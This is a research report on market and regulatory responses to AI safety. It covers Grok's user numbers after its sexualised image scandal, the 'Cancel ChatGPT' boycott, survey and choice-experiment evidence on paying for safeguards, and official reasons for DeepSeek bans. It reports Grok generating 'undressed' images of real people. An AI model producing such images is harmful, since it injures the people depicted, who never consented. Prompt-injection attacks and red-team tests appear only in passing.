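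Kantrowitz adds that 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, and that xAI tried to attract them with features such as an anime companion that would engage in sexual fantasies. The percentage isn't strong evidence about the scandal, since it covers six months and Claude's users were 77.8% male. Nobody seems to have asked the people who installed Grok in January why they did, so it's unclear how much of the increase each explanation accounts for.

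Grok's growth is unlikely to have hidden a mass departure of disgusted users offset by even more new ones. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the March brief, reports that Grok's churn, the share of users who stop using an app, fell by seven percentage points between August and February, to about 36%, and that the average time its daily users spent in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22. A mass departure in January should have raised churn and reduced time in the app.

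The people harmed were those in the photographs, who mostly weren't users of the tool. Catastrophic misuse poses a fairly similar externality problem, and users did not punish xAI for harming outsiders even though the harm was public. The two cases differ in demand. Many people evidently wanted the images, but hardly anyone wants help with a pathogen, so a chatbot that failed to refuse bioweapons requests wouldn't attract customers in the same way.

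### Grok's losses came later

Grok's share peaked in February and then fell for months. The table shows figures from Apptopia's briefs, including those for ChatGPT and Claude, which are relevant to the second controversy.

| Share of daily US chatbot app users | ChatGPT | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Almost 52% | 8% | – |
| December 2025 | – | 12% | Under 2% |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 15.2% | About 1.5% |
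| February 2026 | 42% | 15.3% | Nearly 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 13.5% | 10% |
| May 2026 | – | 10.6%* | About 17% |
| June 2026 | – | 8.7%* | – |
| July 2026 | – | – | 16.6%* |
| August 2026 | – | – | 14.4%* |

\* Counts Meta AI as part of the market, which lowers every other app's share.

The change of method exaggerates Grok's fall. Meta AI had 15% of daily users in June (Blacker, 2026, *GenAI Chatbots*), and without Meta AI, Grok's 8.7% would have been about 10%. But Grok's daily users in the United States did drop 28.2% between April and June, according to the July brief of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Its downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic figures that Social Media Today took from the Wall Street Journal. Similarweb, which tracks web and app traffic, ranked Grok second in the world among chatbot apps in January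 and fifth in April, as reported in Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

A delayed penalty for the scandal is possible, but it doesn't fit the timing of the decline well, because users knew about the images in January and Grok's daily numbers kept rising through February. Social Media Today suggests that interest shrank because X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. If so, Grok lost users partly because it became harder to misuse. But the restriction was also a price increase, and a paywall on harmless features would have driven away some free users too.

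Most of the people who left were casual users. By June, 57% of Grok's remaining users were what Apptopia calls high-frequency users, and that percentage was growing as the total fell, which would fit with many people having installed the app out of curiosity. Competition probably also contributed. The share of Grok's users who also used Claude rose 171% from January to May, to 11.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the June brief. In August xAI released a new model, Grok 4.6, and US downloads rose 16.6% to 1.9 million, the first monthly increase since January. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the September brief, reports a 1.9% rise in daily users for the same month.

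xAI's parent company has a more cheerful number. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features on 31 March, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Downloads of the separate app were already falling by then. The two trends are compatible if SpaceX's count includes people who use Grok inside X, which had about 550 million users by the figures in Social Media Today (2026). Someone who presses a Grok button under a post hasn't chosen Grok over ChatGPT in any meaningful way, so the app figures are the better guide to what users prefer.

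SpaceX warned investors in a filing that Grok's looser modes could lead to "user or advertiser backlash", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in such filings, so this isn't evidence that users were leaving over the images.

### The weekend people deleted ChatGPT

On Friday 27 February 2026, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Users on Reddit and X spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT", and some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). One Reddit post received 30,000 upvotes. The operator of the QuitGPT campaign's Instagram account told Axios that the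 account had gained about 10,000 followers (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*).

The protesters objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of opportunism for taking the deal after supporting Anthropic's position, and others pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports President Trump. None of these complaints was about how easily a criminal could get ChatGPT to help with a weapon. Anthropic's conditions were usage restrictions, which limit what a paying customer may do, and Anthropic could have set the same ones even if Claude's filters against terrorists had been useless. Altman also said that OpenAI's contract contained the same core limits. The weekend therefore tested whether users would switch over a developer's principles and politics, and it provides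 no evidence about their view of misuse safeguards.

The most quoted number from that weekend is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. It comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which analyzes data from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps. The table gives Lee's other US figures, each as a change from the day before.

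| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

A 295% increase means that nearly four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before. The number of people depends on how many usually delete it, and Lee gives no counts. If an app had 10 million users and 10,000 deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295% increase would bring the day's total to 39,500. The extra 29,500 would be only about 0.3% of all users. Lee found that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their earlier level. In the hypothetical example, that would mean 80,000 extra deletions over four days, or 0.8% of users. Some of those people would still have accounts and could keep using the website.

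The falls in downloads and daily users also look smaller in context. Saturday's 13% drop in ChatGPT downloads only cancelled Friday's 14% rise, and by Sunday downloads were about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily users fell by about 17% over the two days, but many people use ChatGPT for work and would have used it less at the weekend anyway. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at 2%.

Visits to ChatGPT's website fell more, by 17% against the previous week. Lee dates that comparison to 23 February, a Monday, so part of the drop may again come from comparing a Sunday with a working day. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because visits to Claude's website rose 6% on the same comparison.

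Anger was easier to find in the reviews than in the user numbers. One-star ratings for ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday, and people posted more than 5,000 on Monday 2 March. But leaving a bad review takes little effort, and 5,000 is a tiny number for an app that averaged 244.9 million daily mobile users worldwide in April, according to Similarweb data in Aaj News. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose 3% on that Monday.

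ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, Lee notes, so if 1% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A protest can therefore greatly change the smaller company's business with little effect on the larger one's.

### Claude was already climbing

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, up from 124th on 28 January. Much of that rise came before the Pentagon dispute reached its climax. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd before the ads aired and stayed in the top ten afterwards. In Lee's data, however, Claude was more than 20 places below first on 22 February, so either its rank fell for a while or the two sources used different charts.

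Apptopia's March brief credits Claude's success mainly to product improvements and advertising that encouraged installs, and "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". Earlier data partly support this. Claude's churn fell from 55% in August to 36% in February, which a weekend of protest can't explain, and its share of US daily users more than doubled in February, nearly all of which came before the deal.

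Still, Apptopia probably understates the dispute's effect. Going by Lee's figures, Claude's US downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Gradual improvements don't produce a jump like that. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories from other chatbots, which made switching easier, but people still needed a reason to switch that weekend. Some new users were more than curious, since Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday.

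Claude's gain may have come from publicity as well as admiration for Anthropic. The dispute gave Claude a lot of free publicity, and first place in the charts attracts people who don't know how an app got there. Grok's downloads had roughly doubled in early January, when news coverage of it was very negative. If good and bad news can both double an app's downloads, some of Claude's gain probably came from being in the news at all. Some people may also have wanted any alternative to ChatGPT, since US downloads of Google's Gemini, which took no part in the dispute, rose 9% that weekend, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%.

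### How long the shift lasted

Claude kept its new users for months. Apptopia's April brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), reports that Claude's share of US daily users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, when Americans downloaded it 7.4 million times. ChatGPT's share fell 3.3 points in the same month, from 42% to 38.7%. That was only slightly faster than its earlier decline from 57% in August to 42% in February, which averaged 2.5 points a month.

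User numbers support the same conclusion. Apptopia says the market grew 5% in March. If February's total is 100, ChatGPT fell by 1.4, from 42 to about 40.6, while Claude rose by 6.5, from about 4 to 10.5. ChatGPT's net loss was about 3% of its daily users, but more people may have left and been replaced by newcomers. Its downloads rose 8% that month despite the boycott.

Many of Claude's new users didn't give up ChatGPT. In January, 58.3% of people who used Claude's app also used ChatGPT's, and by May this rose to 65.8%. Apptopia's June brief concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, although Claude's US daily users had grown by 1,100% since the start of the year and ChatGPT's had fallen by 12%. A test in the July brief qualifies this conclusion. Apptopia looked at people who used one chatbot and then downloaded another, in four combinations of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.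 In three of them, people then spent more time in their old app. But ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. This looks more like people dividing their work between two tools than boycotting ChatGPT.

Claude also kept growing long after the protest, from 10% in March to about 17% in May, which suggests that other causes had taken over. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets at the time because Anthropic was gaining ground in coding and among businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT still grew worldwide. Its global share had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May, but it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 245 million for Claude, according to the Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*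 (2026).

By August, Claude's US daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, and monthly downloads had fallen to 3.2 million, 57% below March. Claude's share was still 14.4%, up from 1.3% in December. Anthropic therefore kept most of its gains, but the app data don't show whether people came because of the Pentagon dispute, an advertisement or a need for coding help.

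## What people and companies say they want in surveys

App data show what people did, and surveys can help explain why. In 2025 and 2026, pollsters repeatedly found that large majorities of Americans wanted rules for AI safety. But they rarely asked whether people would pay more for a safer chatbot or give up one with weak safeguards, and there appears to be no published survey or experiment on whether people would do either because of catastrophic misuse in particular.

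### Support for rules

The most relevant poll is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. Respondents chose between two policies. One would require companies to build guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons, into their most advanced models. The other would impose no regulation and make users solely responsible for illegal activity. Voters preferred the guardrails by 78% to 8%. The wording also mentioned AI evading human control, so the result doesn't measure support for bioweapons safeguards alone. The institute is a policy group polling on its own subject, but it published results for several wordings, in which support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%.

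YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 American adults in April what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Most (76%) said the tools should not be allowed to give instructions for making weapons, while 7% said they should. More people objected to instructions for making illegal drugs (86%) and to hate speech (85%). Weapons may have drawn fewer objections because some respondents thought of guns rather than nerve agents.

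The best-known result comes from a nationally representative Gallup survey in 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But the question combined two subjects, so a person worried only about stolen bank details would also have favored the rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

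Other polls found much the same. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it meant losing the lead in AI to China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries generally put safety ahead of innovation when they compared hypothetical regulations. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of respondents wanted companies to disclose their safety-test results, which would give buyers some of the information they now lack. All of these questions were about what governments should require rather than what respondents would buy.

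### Worried people still use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, of whom 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2026). Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the question may account for some of the increase.

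The age groups suggest that those national figures don't simply combine worried people who avoid AI with relaxed people who use it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, against 37% of those aged 50 and over), and people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, found that 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots and still used them at least weekly. F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits from publicizing such worries.

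General worry about AI also gives people little reason to choose one developer over another. A person who distrusts the whole industry might use ChatGPT less, but wouldn't necessarily switch to Claude.

### How an experiment puts a price on a feature

A choice experiment avoids some of these problems by making people give something up. Participants choose repeatedly between products whose features and prices vary at random, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much participants value each feature.

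The best published example for chatbots is Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether the answers included sponsored content.

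Zou's model gives each plan a score:

U = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price + ε

Review, Train and Ads are 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β measures how strongly a feature or an extra dollar affects the choice, and ε covers everything else. If V is the score without ε, the chance that a person picks plan 1 over plan 2 is e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂). Dividing β_review by β_price gives the willingness to pay to avoid human review, which is the price difference that would cancel out its effect.

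Suppose β_price is −0.04, which roughly matches Zou's finding that each extra dollar lowers a plan's chance of being chosen by one percentage point, and β_review is −0.448. If two plans cost the same and only one involves human review, about 61% of people choose the one without it. If that plan costs $11.20 more, the split returns to 50–50, because 0.448 / 0.04 = 11.2.

Zou estimates that people valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and avoiding training at $2.97. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. This makes sense if people were thinking about their own exposure.

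The dollar amounts are probably too high, since nobody had to pay them. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The estimates also leave out the cases where people chose neither plan. The ranking of the three features is more reliable than the amounts.

Zou's trust rankings are another reason not to predict sales from attitudes. Among respondents who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but 7% of users mainly used Claude and 58% mainly used ChatGPT. Many people had never tried Claude, and its users rated it much higher than other people did.

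An academic experiment covers safety more directly but leaves out price. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems for medical care, bank loans or education. Each person made 11 choices between two systems, each displaying four of 11 ethical principles. Privacy came first, followed by fairness, transparency and trust. Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, came fifth.

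Non-maleficence had a coefficient of 0.144, measured against solidarity, the least popular principle. This implies that about 54% of people would choose a system offering non-maleficence over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity. That average combines very different groups. The researchers labelled 47% of participants "ethically disengaged" because responsibility was the only principle that clearly affected their choices. Another 8% were "safety conscious". Their coefficient for non-maleficence was 2.08, which implies that they would choose the safer system 89% of the time.

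The experiment doesn't show that a developer could win that 8% with strong misuse safeguards. Participants imagined themselves as patients, borrowers or students, so the harm they wanted to avoid was mostly to themselves. Non-maleficence mattered more to them in the medical scenario and less in the financial one, which fits this reading.

People will pay for protection when they would bear the loss themselves and can calculate it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed no data leak, and their average bid was close to the theoretically optimal amount. The result doesn't show whether they would pay anything to prevent harm to other people.

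### The missing experiment on catastrophic misuse

Two larger studies registered for 2026 probably won't settle this either, because neither lists misuse safeguards among the features it varies. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) was designed to have roughly 5,000 American adults choose between assistants that differ in provider, performance, access and price. *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026) was designed to show 2,310 European students plans that vary in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, subject area and image generation.

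An experiment on catastrophic misuse could use the same method but add to each plan's description the result of an independent red-team test, such as "testers obtained dangerous help with bioweapons in 2 (or 40, or 95) of 100 attempts". The researchers would vary this number independently of price, accuracy, data protection and the share of harmless requests the chatbot refuses. Otherwise participants might assume that a safer chatbot is more annoying, or that one with weak safeguards also leaks their data.

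Some participants would instead see a test result for attacks in which planted instructions make the chatbot steal the user's own files. Comparing the value people place on preventing these attacks with the value they place on the bioweapons safeguard would show how much less they pay to protect strangers than themselves. Another group would learn that criminals could download an equally capable model for free. If that group valued the bioweapons safeguard less, it would suggest people pay for safeguards because they expect to prevent harm, and stop when they think their choice makes no difference.

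Participants making hypothetical choices would still have no money at stake, but *PRISM-X* (2026) used a method that could fix this. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. The researchers then picked one model at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost price could buy it at that price. If the cost price is $4, a person who bids $6 pays $4 and a person who bids $3 gets nothing. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, participants do best by bidding honestly. Researchers could take bids for the same model with and without a bioweapons filter, using a model too weak to give an attacker real help.

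Even a small willingness to pay for safeguards would matter commercially. In the example of suppliers A and B, safeguards added about 5% to the price, which would be about $1 on a $20 subscription. If the average user would pay $2 for them, a developer could recover the cost from its customers. If users would pay almost nothing, developers would need some other reason to fund safeguards.

### What business buyers mean by security

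Security ranks near the top of buyers' priorities in business surveys, but it nearly always means protection of the buyer's data. The surveys below come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The most useful is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), because it has separate questions about what matters to companies and why they changed their AI tools. Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) covers how companies select suppliers. In March, Futurum (2026) announced a later survey of 820 decision makers. The often-quoted figures from that survey appear in Futurum's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform*, an article that a language model wrote and no editor reviewed. The table also includes surveys by the venture capital firm a16z (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*)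 and the consultancy KPMG (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Where security appears | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 3,003 US decision makers; figures are for companies with at least 5,000 employees | 75% call "security, privacy and data handling" very important; 78% say this of accuracy | Sells access to survey panels of business buyers |
| Futurum, 2025 | 876 decision makers | 51% select suppliers on data handling and privacy; 52% on AI expertise, 45% on price | Advises technology companies |
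| Futurum, early 2026 | 820 decision makers | 53% name privacy and security as an adoption challenge; 55% name reliability | Advises technology companies |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at large companies, not a random sample | Data security is one reason for preferring closed models | a16z has invested in OpenAI |
| KPMG, early 2026 | Business leaders | Data security, privacy and risk are the top influence on AI strategy for 91% | Sells consulting |

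None of these results covers whether a supplier's model would help someone outside the company commit a crime. In KPMG's survey, 44% of leaders did name "cyber and employee misuse" as the hardest challenge AI poses for society by 2030, up from 32%. Some may have been thinking of criminal hackers, but the question was about society, not about choosing a supplier.

Futurum's 53% figure doesn't show how companies choose AI suppliers either, because a company can consider privacy its biggest difficulty in adopting AI and still think every supplier handles it equally well or badly.

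Morning Consult's question about actual changes is better evidence. Among the largest companies that changed their AI tools in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, compared with 49% for quality and 22% for lower cost. But most of these changes were additions. Of all the largest companies, 44% added at least one platform and only 5% cut the number they used. A company that adds a supplier because it handles data well hasn't necessarily penalized its existing one.

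Anthropic's growth among large companies seems to reflect its models' capabilities more than its safeguards. The share of companies in the a16z survey using its models rose by 25% after May 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to its most advanced models, and the executives cited rapid improvements in capability as the reason for using them in software development and data analysis.

### Why answers and purchases differ

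Voters who support mandatory guardrails in a survey don't pay more for a subscription or have more requests refused as a result. The Gallup and Change Research questions do mention a drawback, but it is one for the country as a whole, either slower progress or a lost lead over China.

Social desirability may add to the gap, since few people want to tell a pollster that they don't care about AI misuse. The effect is probably modest here, because several of these surveys were online and people tend to be franker without an interviewer. Vague wording is a bigger problem, because "AI safety" can refer to bioweapons, wrong medical advice or leaked passwords, and a question that covers all of them will get more support than a question about any one of them.

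Lack of knowledge also keeps people from acting on their concerns. About 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing made more difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. If most people don't know how a chatbot uses their own data, few will know how it performed in a bioweapons test.

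A person can support strict rules and use a chatbot with weak safeguards without contradiction, because a law would bind every developer, while cancelling one subscription would barely reduce the danger. Some of the gap between what people say in surveys and what they do would therefore remain even if every respondent were honest and well informed.

Polls of the whole population can also fail to reflect the views of a particular developer's users. In YouGov's survey, 76% of adults said that AI tools should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of real adults, yet Grok's share of users had risen while it was producing such images. Both can be true because Grok's users were a small minority of adults, and 11% of respondents said such images should be allowed.

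## The reasons governments gave for banning DeepSeek and blocking Grok

Government bans are better evidence of specific concerns than polls are, because a government usually has to give a written reason and name the rule that allows the ban, while poll respondents can leave "safety" undefined. Authorities in Europe, Asia, Australia and North America restricted DeepSeek between January 2025 and October 2026, mostly citing concerns about data and Chinese control. The clearest warning that criminals could misuse the model came from a witness in Kansas. In early 2026, by contrast, regulators acted against Grok because of what the chatbot would produce.

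### Privacy law in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, did not apply to it. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data.

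The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations. DeepSeek's privacy policy existed only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. The company kept the data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires, had no representative in the EU and had not properly answered the authority's questions. The order does not address the content of the chatbot's answers, including whether any were dangerous.

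The Garante had earlier taken similar action against OpenAI. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over privacy and later fined the company €15 million, a fine OpenAI appealed, according to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). OpenAI got the ban lifted within weeks by improving its privacy notices and letting users opt out of having their data used for training. The Garante did not base the ban or the fine on how well ChatGPT refused questions about weapons.

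A second Italian authority, the competition regulator, investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its chatbot may produce false information. It closed the case in return for binding commitments, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). That case concerned wrong answers, which hurt the person who asked, rather than misuse of the chatbot.

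South Korea offers the best evidence of what would satisfy a regulator. Its privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent device information and the text of users' prompts to companies abroad without consent, including a firm linked to ByteDance. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean stores on 15 February, on the commission's recommendation, and brought it back on 28 April. Christakis and Raj report that between those dates DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance-linked firm, let users opt out of training, wrote a privacy policy in Korean, fixed security flaws and began to check users' ages. The commission accepted these changes, although none of them would stop an adult from asking about nerve agents.

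Several Korean ministries, including defence and foreign affairs, separately blocked DeepSeek for their own staff. The industry ministry cited security, according to Claims Journal's *Government Regulators Increase Scrutiny of DeepSeek for Security and Privacy* (2025). The country's intelligence service complained on 9 February that the app collected too much personal information, including typing patterns, and could send chat records to Chinese companies' servers.

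### Bans on government devices

Most of the other restrictions applied only to people who worked for the government. On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, saying it was a Chinese product that might leak data across the border (*DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*). The ministry relied on 2019 principles for products that endanger national cyber security, so it didn't need a new rule for AI. On 3 February the premier, Cho Jung-tai, announced a ban on all government use and added concerns about copyright, censorship and biased training data (Taipei Times, 2025). Neither he nor the ministry listed misuse as a reason. Public universities and research institutions could still ask for permission to use DeepSeek.

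Australia followed on 4 February, banning DeepSeek from government devices. (Christakis and Raj give the 25th, but the Department of Home Affairs' own list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, gives the 4th.) The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Foster told government bodies to manage the risks from the company's extensive data collection and from the exposure of that data to extrajudicial directions.

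The same list includes a 2023 direction on TikTok and a direction on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, that the department published 17 days after the DeepSeek direction. TikTok and Kaspersky's software can't give users instructions for making a pathogen, so a government that treats all three products alike is probably worried about something they share, such as access to the device and a foreign state's influence over the company.

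The Czech Republic gave the most detailed explanation, in the 34 numbered paragraphs of *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), issued by its national cyber-security agency, NÚKIB. The agency cited Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services and to report security flaws to a ministry within two days without telling foreigners. It also cited attacks on the Czech foreign ministry since 2022 by hackers linked to Chinese intelligence. Its other reasons were that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and that its Android app had faults that could let malicious software steal passwords. The agency considered attackers who might spy on DeepSeek's users or take over their phones, but not criminals who might ask the chatbot for help.

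NÚKIB mentions weapons only indirectly, when it describes the company's ties to the Chinese military and notes that a professor of DeepSeek's founder had worked on autonomous vehicles for battlefields. The agency also refers once, without explanation, to partners who had pointed out the "problematic nature of the language model", and some of them may have had weak refusals in mind. Elsewhere it discusses the model's answers only as censorship and propaganda, and not as part of the justification for the warning.

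The Czech government approved a ban on using DeepSeek on state-owned devices on 9 July 2025, the same date as the warning. The ban and the warning both exempt DeepSeek's open models if an organization runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers, according to NÚKIB (2025).

### American agencies and states

The US Navy was one of the first authorities to act. On 24 January 2025 it told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing potential security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and usage. The words "ethical" and "usage" are broad enough to include misuse, but the Navy can't have been responding to the first red-team report on R1, which KELA published three days later. The Pentagon began to block the service on its networks on 28 January, after some staff had used the chatbot for about two days. NASA prohibited it on 31 January to protect the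 agency's data.

The only official notice that plainly mentions criminals came from the House of Representatives. On 30 January its chief administrative officer told staff that "threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software and infect devices", as quoted by Christakis and Raj. This could mean that criminals were using the model to write malware, or only that they were hiding malware in fake DeepSeek apps. Either way, the officer was warning staff about infected devices in Congress, which would harm the buyer rather than outsiders.

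Governors and state technology officers mostly repeated the argument about data. Virginia's executive order of 11 February cites research finding that the app contained code that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States. Oregon's memo, issued a day later, cites the app's collection of "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can identify the person typing. Arkansas banned DeepSeek along with the Chinese social apps RedNote and Lemon8. Alabama classed it as "harmful technology", a term that doesn't specify the expected harm.

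The Department of Homeland Security extended the restrictions to the whole civilian government in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it published only in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). They can request exceptions. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the department acted on a federal council's recommendation and under a 2018 supply-chain security law. That law addresses the risk that someone will tamper with a product to spy on its buyer or disrupt the buyer's work.

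The department did not specify the threats behind its decision, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). Misuse is therefore harder to rule out as a motive for this ban than for any other. CAISI had already published DeepSeek's poor results by then, and the council could have read them. However, the results on hijacked agents fit a supply-chain law much better than those on malicious requests.

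### What Congress passed

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a separate bill, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 February 2025. It would require federal agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor app or service from DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High Flyer. The bill's text contains no reasons for the requirement, but its sponsors cited surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*.

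PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* page listed the bill as still in committee in July 2026. Its Senate companion had not advanced past committee by June. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Two provisions of the annual defense act for 2026 did become law, in December 2025. The broader one, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer from its systems. Contractors may not use it in their Pentagon work either. The secretary of defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research, security testing or counterterrorism. The other provision, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies'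 systems. Drafts of the 2027 act also deal with AI procurement and adversaries' AI, according to the research institute LawAI.

Section 1532 also requires the secretary to consider excluding models from other developers that appear on certain government lists, are based in a country such as China or Russia, or are controlled by such a country. Congress did not include a test of whether models help with weapons, and an American company would not meet these criteria merely by lacking safeguards.

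| Authority and date | Scope | Legal basis | Stated reason | Misuse by others mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 30 January 2025 | Data of everyone in Italy | GDPR | Unclear use of data, storage in China, no EU representative | No |
| US House, 30 January 2025 | Official use by staff | Internal notice | Malicious software | Yes, as a danger to House devices |
| Taiwan, 31 January 2025 | Public bodies, state companies, critical infrastructure | 2019 cyber-security principles | Chinese product, risk of leaks | No |
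| Australia, 4 February 2025 | Government systems and devices | Protective Security Policy Framework | Data collection and exposure to extrajudicial directions | Not in the reasons quoted |
| Virginia, 11 February 2025 | State devices and networks, public universities | Executive Order 46 | Possible transfer of login data to China Mobile, weak encryption | Not in the reasons reported |
| Oregon, 12 February 2025 | State devices and networks | Administrative memo | Typing patterns, storage in China | Not in the reasons reported |
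| South Korea, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | New downloads | Personal Information Protection Act | Prompts sent abroad without consent | No |
| Kansas, 8 April 2025 | State devices and networks | State law | Control by a "country of concern" | In testimony, but not in the bill's title |
| Czech Republic, 9 July 2025 | State-owned devices; warning for critical infrastructure | Government resolution; Cyber Security Act | Chinese law, data collection, insecure app | No |
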